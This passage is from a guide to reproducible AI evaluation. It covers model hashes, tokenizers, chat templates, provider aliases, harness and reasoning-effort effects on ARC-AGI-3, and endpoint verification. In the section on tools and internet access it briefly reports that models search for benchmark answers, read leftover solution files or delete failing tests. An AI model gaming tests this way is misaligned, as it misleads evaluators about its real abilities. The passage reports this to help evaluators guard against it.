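Suppose the model gets its score for the token "Canberra" by multiplying a stored weight of 0.1 by 20. A 32-bit file stores that weight as the pattern 3DCCCCCD. Converting the file to 16 bits changes the pattern to 2E66, which stands for about 0.09998, the nearest value the shorter format allows. The file's hash changes completely, but Canberra's score falls only from 2 to 1.9995 and its probability from 66.52% to 66.51%, a difference that no ordinary test would detect. Moving the same numbers into a different type of file without rounding also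 changes the hash but leaves the calculation unchanged. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits alters the numbers more and can change which of two closely scored tokens ranks higher.

Different file hashes don't prove that two models behave differently. An evaluator who converts a model should record the hashes from before and after, plus the conversion program and its version, so that someone else can repeat the conversion.

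Editing the tokenizer, the file that matches pieces of text to the numbers the model works with, can change the answers without changing the weights. If an edit swaps the entries for Canberra and Sydney, the model still gives its highest score to the same number, but the software prints "Sydney" for it. Across a hundred questions, the correct answers fall from about 67 to about 24, while the hashes of the weight files stay the same. Real edits are usually subtler, such as a change in how the tokenizer splits long numbers.

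The chat template can have a similar effect. This short piece of code combines the system prompt and the user's message into the single text the model receives, with markers showing who is speaking. If the template leaves out the marker where the model's answer should begin, the model may continue the question instead of answering it. A template can also insert a default system prompt that the evaluator never wrote. Developers often store the template inside one of the tokenizer's files, so a hash of the weights alone does not cover it.

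The table assumes that someone makes each change in a repository, and that the manifest leaves out the read-me page.

| Change | Weight hashes | Manifest hash | Commit identifier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers in another file format | New | New | New | Same |
| Weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits | New | New | New | Nearly the same |
| Two tokenizer entries swapped | Same | New | New | Wrong answers |
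| Chat template edited | Same | New | New | Can change a great deal |
| Read-me page corrected | Same | Same | New | Same |

The manifest should therefore cover every file that can affect an answer. That includes all weight files, any adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning), the file describing the architecture, the tokenizer, the chat template, the default sampling settings and any code that comes with the model. Evaluators who substitute their own template should list theirs instead. The manifest can omit documentation and spare copies in other formats.

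### What providers promise about a name

An evaluator without the weight files cannot hash them and depends on the model name in the request. A snapshot name refers to one fixed release, while the provider can point an alias to a different model. The large American providers use both, and the two can look alike.

Anthropic makes the firmest promise. Its *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood in November 2026, guarantees that the weights and configuration behind a model ID do not change and that any updated version gets a new ID. The names can still confuse readers because they stopped ending in a date with the Claude 4.6 generation. claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. A report on the older model should give the full name, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

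Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change under the same model ID and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It stated in its 2025 documentation that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform, but its newer page on versioning omits this statement. Evaluators who use a Claude model through Amazon's or Google's cloud should record the platform.

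OpenAI presents snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". But in October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed only one name for that model, gpt-6-astra, with no dated version. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, and chat-latest follows whatever model ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that chat-latest moved in August, October and November 2026. It also calls chat-latest a "snapshot", so that word alone doesn't guarantee a fixed model. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour won't change after researchers have published results on it.

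OpenAI can also fix the software around a model without renaming the model. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how both models received images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Image scores from September 23 and September 26 therefore belong to two different test items with the same name. Some changes of this kind matter less. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged.

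Google promises the least about whether a name will keep referring to the same model. Its guide to Gemini models classes names as stable, preview, latest or experimental, and says stable models "usually don't change". Google switches names containing "latest" to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. It can also redirect requests for a stable model to a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on August 13, 2026, and by October 8, according to its changelog, it was sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On October 8 it also began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

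Google announced in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that its "latest" alias would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on March 6, 2026. Its changelog records the alias's previous switch, in January, but not this one, so the announcement is the main evidence that it happened. OpenAI's changelog records that on March 16 the company pointed gpt-5.3-chat-latest to a newer model, 13 days after introducing the name.

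Google also retired the old preview, gemini-3-pro-preview, on March 9. A reply under the announcement said that requests to the old name would return an error, but according to the changelog, the name now points to 3.1 Pro Preview. An evaluator who relied on an error to signal the change would have unknowingly tested a different model. Google gave 11 days' notice of the shutdown, less than the two-week minimum for previews in its guide.

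### What comes back with a response

Providers usually return a model name with each answer. OpenAI's API reference, *Chat*, defines the "model" field as the model used for the response, and Google has a similar field called modelVersion. Evaluators should save this field for every task, because it can reveal that requests were redirected to a different model during a run. But the name is still the provider's own report. If the provider's software copies the requested name into the field, the log will show that name whichever model answered.

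OpenAI has also returned a system fingerprint, a code it described as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on its servers. A new fingerprint halfway through a test gave an evaluator reason to investigate, but it didn't necessarily mean a new model, because the code also changed when users altered their request settings. An unchanged fingerprint didn't guarantee the same answers either. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that responses often still vary when the fingerprint matches and the user has fixed the seed, the starting number for the random draws. The fingerprint was useful only for comparing one response with another, because outsiders can't recompute it as they can a file hash. By September 2026, OpenAI had marked the field as deprecated, so evaluators shouldn't rely on it staying available.

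### The Gemini 2.5 Pro redirection

Even a date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the name will always refer to the same model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under an experimental name on March 25, 2025, and added a paid preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, on April 4. On May 6 it released an updated preview, whose name ended in 05-06, and began answering requests for the March preview with the new model.

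Google did announce the change, near the end of a post about better coding performance. In that post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the earlier version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". Willison (2025) missed this at first and rushed out an update to his Gemini software to support the new name, then read to the end of the post and found that the update was unnecessary.

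Other developers were angry because they had tuned their products to the March model and found the new one worse at some tasks. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they worked out which names still led to the original. The poster who led the discussion reported that the response data for the experimental name still identified the March model. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) quoted a response with the same result. On a public test of recall from long texts, the March and May previews now scored nearly the same, while the experimental version kept the original's higher score.

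Users in the first thread also tested Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, where the same names were available. With the temperature at zero and the seed fixed, they compared the output text, token probabilities and token counts. The March and May previews gave completely different results, and the March preview matched the experimental version exactly. If the users were right, the same dated name led to the March model on Vertex AI and to the May model on another Google service. The redirection is certain because Google announced it. The users' method was sensible, but the Vertex finding depends on forum posts that summarize the comparison. *Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names*, below, covers more rigorous statistical tests of this kind.

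On June 26, Google redirected both dated previews to the stable version, gemini-2.5-pro. In the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer who had noticed a drop in quality asked whether Google had silently switched the model, and a reply confirmed the redirection and pointed to the changelog. In under three months, requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 had gone to three different models. Anyone who reports a score under such a name therefore also needs to give the platform and the dates of the test.

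### A signed statement in place of a certificate

A chemical supplier identifies a batch in a certificate of analysis. A developer could do the same for an evaluator who has only an endpoint, in a few lines such as these, with invented details:

> From 3 to 14 November 2026, all requests from account 4471 to example-model-2 went to checkpoint ex2-0918. The SHA-256 hash of that checkpoint's manifest is 9f3c[…]. We served an 8-bit conversion of those files.

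Someone with authority at the developer would sign the statement, and the evaluator would publish it with the results.

| Part of the statement | What it establishes | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checkpoint identifier | Where the developer can find the same weights again | That the developer never reuses the label |
| Manifest hash | Exactly which files the developer means | That it hashed the files behind the endpoint |
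| Dates and account | Which test runs the statement covers | That no request in that period went elsewhere |
| Signature | Who made the statement, and that nobody has altered it since | That the statement is true |

The hash is useful even though the evaluator can't recompute it. Two evaluators who receive the same hash know that the developer claims to have served them both the same weights. If the developer gives one hash for the version it sent out for testing and another for the released model, readers can see whether anything changed in between. In the Llama 4 Maverick case, a hash for the version on LMArena would have let anyone who downloaded the public files see that the two versions didn't match. The developer's statement has to mention any conversion of the weights, because rounding alone would change the hash.

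A developer can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them, since nobody can work backwards from 64 characters to billions of numbers, or guess the numbers and check the guess. Publishing the hash commits the developer to one set of files. If a regulator or court later gets access to the stored checkpoint, its staff can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. This works only if the developer keeps those files.

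Signing through Sigstore would add an entry to the public log, which makes it hard to backdate a statement after a dispute has begun. The entry might also reveal that an unreleased model exists. The OpenSSF format allows private Sigstore servers, which would avoid revealing the model, but outsiders then couldn't search the log.

A signed statement does not prove that the endpoint ran the weights it identifies. A developer could hash one checkpoint and serve another, by mistake or on purpose, and the signature would still be valid. Evaluators can look for signs of a mismatch by running statistical tests on the outputs. Hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, would let them rely less on the developer's word. Even without those checks, a signed statement is better than a report's claim that the evaluator tested "the release model", because the statement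 is specific enough that someone with access to the developer's files and server logs could prove it false.

Signing tools may eventually attach such statements to the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes building on signed models to create tamper-proof records about them. Maruseac and colleagues plan to extend the OpenSSF format to include details such as the model version and the hardware used. The format already has an optional section for extra fields, which could hold a checkpoint identifier, although custom fields were not yet supported in June 2025.

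## The prompt, settings, tools and scaffold as part of what is tested

Two evaluators can test weight files with identical hashes and still publish different scores, because the scores also depend on the software that runs the model. That software has to put the question in the format used in training, pick each token, determine when to stop and carry out any tool calls. Evaluators who don't choose these settings themselves are using defaults that someone else chose.

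Toxicology studies report the substance used to deliver a chemical along with the dose, because an animal may absorb the chemical faster from water than from corn oil. An AI evaluation score likewise describes the weights and configuration together. In several comparisons from 2026, evaluators changed the configuration but kept the weights fixed, and the score changed by more than the usual gap between rival models.

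### System prompt and chat template

The system prompt precedes every task, so one ambiguous sentence in it can lower scores across a whole benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover each game's rules, the model replies in text and the harness extracts the next move from it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5% for that model and linked to an edit of the default system prompt. The new wording explicitly invited the model to write down context to carry forward, and clarified that the harness executes the last action mentioned. A model that had misread the old wording might have named its chosen move first and then discussed an alternative, which the harness would have executed instead. Scores from before and after the edit come from different configurations, although both would be called "standard".

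Evaluators' prompts are usually short, while a product's system prompt can be very long. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to a copy of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that is 950,000 characters long. Someone who tests the model through the programming interface with a two-line prompt is testing something quite different from what people use in the chat product.

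The chat template adds text around the system and user prompts. Evaluators who host a model themselves should save the final text that reaches the model for at least a few tasks, because an unintended default or a missing marker is visible only there. Evaluators who use an endpoint normally can't see the provider's template and should say so.

### Sampling settings

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its highest-scoring answer more often, which raises accuracy if that answer is right and lowers it if it is wrong. In the earlier Canberra example the right answer had the highest score, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of correct answers from 67% to 87%. Suppose instead that Sydney scores 2, Canberra 1 and Melbourne 0. The model then answers Canberra 24% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and never at zero. The two effects partly cancel out over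 a large benchmark, so a change in temperature may barely move the average score while changing many individual answers.

Reports usually leave out settings that the evaluator didn't change. A provider's default temperature still applies to the test, and the provider can change it. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, and the evaluator should record this.

### Reasoning effort

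The benefit of more reasoning depends on the subject, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide notes, and on how much room for improvement is left. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that increasing effort from high to max left the model's score unchanged at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of its three benchmarks, and raised it from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short, so the model's 30.2% there may understate its performance at max effort.

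A two-point difference can change a ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis when set to max, but ties with the other top models at 62 when set to xhigh, one level lower.

In the most complete comparison available, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on two harnesses. The Standard harness passes forward only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for retaining hidden reasoning and compacting long histories.

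| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, going from low to max effort adds 45 points. On the Provider Adapter, scores vary by only about 3 points across effort levels, and the best score is at high rather than max. More effort doesn't always help even on the Standard harness, where the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. More effort also doesn't always cost more. The max run was the cheapest in both columns, probably because a model that plans better makes fewer wasted moves.

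These runs also separate the effects of harness and effort on the two published scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% (Standard harness, max effort) and 99.9% (new harness, high effort). Changing the harness first adds 35.9 points, and then lowering effort from max to high adds another 1.3. Lowering effort first reduces the score by 7.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 45.1. The contributions depend on the order because harness and effort interact, but in either order the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap or more.

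### Token, time and money budgets

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, continues until it finishes, gives up or hits a limit. The International Network refers evaluators to work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents with larger budgets succeeded more often on cyber tasks. A failure at the limit therefore shows only that the agent didn't succeed within that budget. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks within a million tokens and 20 more within five million. Its score is 30% at the first limit and 50% at the second, and a reader who sees the 30% without the limit may assume that the other 70 tasks were too hard for it.

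Benchmarks often count an unfinished task as a wrong answer. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks for which a model produced no full output count as incorrect. ARC Prize found that running Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 games had cost more than its $10,000 testing limit, and announced that it would cap the cost of each game. The leaderboard's notes still limit it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but every GPT-6 Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000, so ARC Prize must have raised or waived the limit since.

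The number of tokens a dollar cap allows changes whenever prices do. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a cap of $100 per game allows 2.5 million of them, ignoring the cost of input. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. Fast mode therefore halves the number of tokens the model can use under a dollar cap, but allows up to 2.5 times as many under a limit on elapsed time. Evaluators should record every limit in the unit used to set it, whether or not any task reached it, and count the tasks that ended because of it.

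### Attempts and how to combine them

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model independently succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. The report can truthfully give the model's score as 20% (pass@1, the average over single attempts) or 67% (pass@5). If the evaluator instead takes the majority answer and needs three correct out of five, the score falls to about 6%.

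Whether pass@5 is appropriate depends on whether the user can recognize a success. An attacker trying to break into a server finds out immediately whether an attempt worked and can try again, so pass@5 describes the threat better. A student who gets five different answers to a homework question has no similar way to tell which one is correct.

The formula works for one task, but applying it to a benchmark average can give a badly wrong result. For example, a model might have an average pass@1 of 20% across 100 tasks. If it has a 20% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 is 67%. If it always solves 20 tasks and never solves the other 80, its pass@5 is still 20%. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, its pass@5 is 46%. Only the results of the separate attempts on each task can distinguish these cases.

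Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering programs. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a single attempt would succeed about 70% of the time. If the model always solved the same tasks, one attempt would also score 99.2%. The single-attempt score (pass@1) therefore lies between about 70% and 99%.

A low temperature can make extra attempts nearly useless. In the example where the model prefers Sydney, five attempts at a temperature of zero produce Sydney five times, apart from the small variations that remain at that setting. At a temperature of 1, at least one of the five is Canberra 75% of the time.

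A score can also include repeated attempts without being labeled pass@k. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues disclose that they reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They did the reruns for GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher effort level, and those for Claude Opus 4.8 with a different model, Fable 5. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game, for an average of 75. Under this rule, a first score of 90 stands and a first score of 60 leads to a rerun with the same odds, which raises the average to 82.5 even though the model hasn't improved. The actual reruns also had the benefit of more reasoning or a stronger model.

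Some systems repeat attempts internally. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* describes sampling several chains of reasoning in parallel and choosing an answer by vote. When ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of a reasoning model, OpenAI told ARC Prize to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. A record of the effort alone would have omitted a setting that raises both accuracy and cost.

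### Tools and internet access

A model with a code interpreter can write a program to solve a problem it would otherwise have to work out in text. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Comparing those results with the human baseline would not be like for like.

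Internet access can raise a model's score legitimately, for example by letting it look up a software library's documentation. But the International Network warns that models also search for benchmark answers online, and recommends turning access off where a task doesn't need it. Its guide lists similar shortcuts that need no internet, such as reading solution files left in the test environment or removing the tests that a program fails. An evaluator who grants access should save the pages the model opened, because the same search may return different results a month later, possibly including a discussion of the benchmark.

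Reports often say only that a model ran "with tools". Tool descriptions are part of the text the model receives, so two evaluators who both provide "a browser" may give quite different instructions for using it.

### Scaffold and context management

A game on ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves, too many to fit in a model's context window, so the scaffold has to drop some of the history. OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games and found two causes in the harness ARC Prize used at the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, keeping only the list of past moves and brief notes. It also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out the game again on every move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

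Retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings that tripled the score, dealt with both problems. The model reached 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the share due to each change is unknown. Its version also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though OpenAI considers the two nearly equal for this kind of text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%.

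Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the same public games to 95.35% with a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Some of the 80-point gain comes from the reruns, but it is far too large for them to explain fully.

The size of a scaffold's effect varies with the task and the model. A passage quoted on Hacker News, apparently from ARC Prize's technical report, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a scaffold from Duke University. With the scaffold, its score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% in another. According to the passage, the scaffold's makers designed it around a small set of public games, so its gains may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Retained reasoning and compaction took GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% on the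 public games, while much the same features took GPT-6 Astra to nearly 100% on ARC Prize's semi-private set. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and add the same number of points to another model's score.

Vendors' comparisons need care for the same reason. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score in the company's own harness with the 30.16% that ARC Prize measured. The difference measures the harness's effect only if both runs used the same games and effort level, and ARC Prize's figure comes from the semi-private set at high effort. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it updated its Codex harness at the same time, so the figure reflects the model and harness together.

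A scaffold needs a version number or, better, the commit identifier of its code. This is especially important for commercial scaffolds, which vendors revise often. Anthropic, for example, made changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 (see *Noticing changes during the test and keeping the model afterwards*).

| Component | What to save | What reports usually omit |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and chat template | Full text, and the final text sent for a few tasks | The prompt that a provider or harness adds by default |
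| Sampling settings | Every value sent, and the defaults for the rest | The defaults |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and any cap on reasoning tokens | The level used for the models in the comparison |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time, money and steps | How many tasks hit a limit |
| Attempts | The result of each attempt and the rule for combining them | Which tasks the evaluator reran, and why |
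| Tools and internet | Tool descriptions, software versions, network rules, pages opened | Everything beyond "with tools" |
| Scaffold | Commit identifier, local changes, rules for trimming history | What the model could still see late in a task |

### ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the Provider Adapter, but it scored 70.3% on the Standard harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored higher on the Standard harness. Mowshowitz put it at 79%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), reporting results that ARC Prize published in December, gives 81.2%.

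The 100% and the 79% come from different setups, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is well ahead. A change of setup moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, more than the 21 points between the two models. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline, so it measures efficiency as well as whether the model finishes the games. A reader can conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra, given its provider's context management, can finish every level about as efficiently as a typical person, and that Fable does better when neither model has such help. The results don't show how Fable would do with help of its own. It can't be assumed to gain the same 30 points, since that would put its score at an impossible 109%.

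Fable has almost certainly had a Provider Adapter run. As of late November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%. That table gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score per release and doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter scores, and 97.72% is far above any score Fable achieved on the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
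|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The top two models switch order between the two setups. Fable leads by 9 to 11 points on the Standard harness and trails by 2.3 with adapters. The adapter gap is much weaker evidence. If the semi-private set still has 55 games, each is worth about 1.8 points, so 2.3 points is little more than one game. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores in September also varied between 98.0% and 99.9% from low to max effort without a clear trend, which suggests that a point or two is within ordinary variation. With three strong models between 97% and 100%, the adapted test has little room left to separate them.

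The adapted runs also have different setups, since each uses features that the model's own provider designed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and Fable's 97.7% are therefore scores for two combinations of model and software. Comparing them is probably right for choosing what to buy, but it doesn't show which set of weights is better at the games.

ARC Prize's results table makes this kind of mistake easy because it puts Standard and adapted scores in a single column. Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, both Standard scores, appear below a row of adapted scores near 100%. Part of the apparent rapid progress from July to November comes from a change of harness. ARC Prize said in its report on GPT-6 Astra that it would publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled, but the table doesn't yet do so.

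### Fixed settings for all models, or the best for each

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about this before the November results. In July, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's 38.3% score for GPT-5.6 Sol by defending its standardized approach, which excludes provider-specific settings, as necessary for fair comparisons (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI recommended comparing models with tests that use the settings it deploys in its own products.

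Fixed settings keep evaluators' tuning skill from affecting the scores. If one team spends a month on a scaffold for one model and an afternoon on another, the scores will partly measure that difference. A plain harness also reveals missing abilities that a clever scaffold would compensate for. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes to rely on, so it treats the missing memory as part of the test.

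A fixed setup can suit some models better than others. The July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available through Claude's. If it had, the models were treated unequally in practice, even though the setup was the same on paper. OpenAI also trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning across steps, so a harness that discards it tests them in a condition few customers would meet. Human players of the same games remember what they were thinking a move ago. The underlying disagreement is whether that kind of memory belongs to the model or to the software around it, which no measurement can decide.

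Testing each model with its best settings is the better choice for a claim about an upper limit, especially a safety claim. A company that says its model can't help with an attack must have tried to make it help, because attackers will. According to the International Network, a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. But nobody can prove that they have found the best settings, so a low score always leaves some doubt about how hard the evaluator tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that readers often can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model, weak elicitation or safeguards.

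Tuning can also inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each result has a standard error of about 7 points, so if the 20 results were independent, the best would be around 63% by chance. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into a handful for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. The split leaves fewer tasks for the reported score, only about 50 from a benchmark of 200.

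The Network's answer to the disagreement is that graders and marking criteria should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This seems right, and it makes a record of the prompts and settings more important whether evaluators keep them the same or tune them for each model. Evaluators who keep them the same need the record because somebody will want to add later models to the comparison, and a standard setup can change, as ARC Prize's did when it edited its prompt and spending limit. Evaluators who tune them need the record because the settings are part of the finding, and readers have to see how much work went into each model, including the failed attempts.

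Publishing both kinds of score is better still, though costly. The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in ARC Prize's grid cost about $359,000 in total. An evaluator with a smaller budget can run the full benchmark in one configuration, then vary the component most likely to matter on a smaller sample of tasks. For long agentic tasks, that is probably how the scaffold handles history, while for short questions reasoning effort is a more sensible starting point.

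## Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names

After choosing a model version, recording its name and fixing the settings, an evaluator still has to check the endpoint, as a laboratory checks a substance on arrival. The provider may be running something else under that name. Some providers have a financial reason to do so, but most of the cases below with a known cause were mistakes.

### How the served model can differ

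A provider can cut costs by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If that model costs a fifth as much to run, giving it 10% of the traffic saves 8% of the computing bill, and a user couldn't detect the switch from any single answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a busy provider might also divert requests to balance its load. Software can also substitute a model by accident. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models locally, ignored the requested model name whenever only one model was running.

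A provider may also run the right model at lower precision, with effects that are hard to predict. Cai and colleagues compared several models with copies rounded to an 8-bit format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while Llama 3 70B stayed at 35.6%. On graduate-level science questions, the rounded 70B model scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%.

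Other differences come from the software around the weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists faulty chat templates, bugs in inference software and changes to a provider's configuration as causes of degraded serving. It says evaluators who host a model themselves are at particular risk. Providers can also add their own system prompt or ignore the settings in a request. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, probed 36 endpoints for two open-weight models. Eight ran 4-bit weights, six appeared to ignore the requested temperature, and two were documented as adding a system prompt. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such endpoints, concludes that the model name "is not a sufficient operational unit".

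### Measured differences between providers

After Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K2 in 2025, many providers began to offer it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes inconsistent performance across these providers and introduces a public check, which sends a fixed set of requests to a provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a runnable version, the check compares the reason each answer ended and the tool calls, which are the structured requests a model outputs to run a search or a program.

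An engineer ran this check on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. On Moonshot's service, 4,000 requests had produced 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM, the published model produced 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that the chat template needed, so the prompt ended without the marker for the model's turn and the model often failed to answer.
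- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded valid calls whose identifiers departed slightly from the official format.

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model to the declared tools, and also rewrites old call identifiers before the model receives them. Running weights with the correct hash would therefore not have been enough to reproduce what Moonshot's customers were using.

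Moonshot later extended the checks. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor scores that users had reported. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service. It then found large differences between its own service and third-party services on another benchmark, and tests of more providers showed that the problem was widespread.

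Scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b can differ considerably between providers and change quickly. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics exam, 32 times on each provider's endpoint. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores and the revised ones from a few days later. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives figures from autumn 2026 for a different test, which combines tool calls, hard exam questions and long documents. It reports each result as a percentage of a reference endpoint's.

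| Provider | AIME 2025, mid-August 2025 | AIME 2025, August 20, 2025 | Accuracy relative to reference, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

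Azure's first score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed it within days. CompactifAI sells compressed models, which probably explains its result. Each exam question is worth 3.3 points, so the gap between 93.3% and 90% is one question and means little, but the gap between 93.3% and 80% is four questions on the median run.

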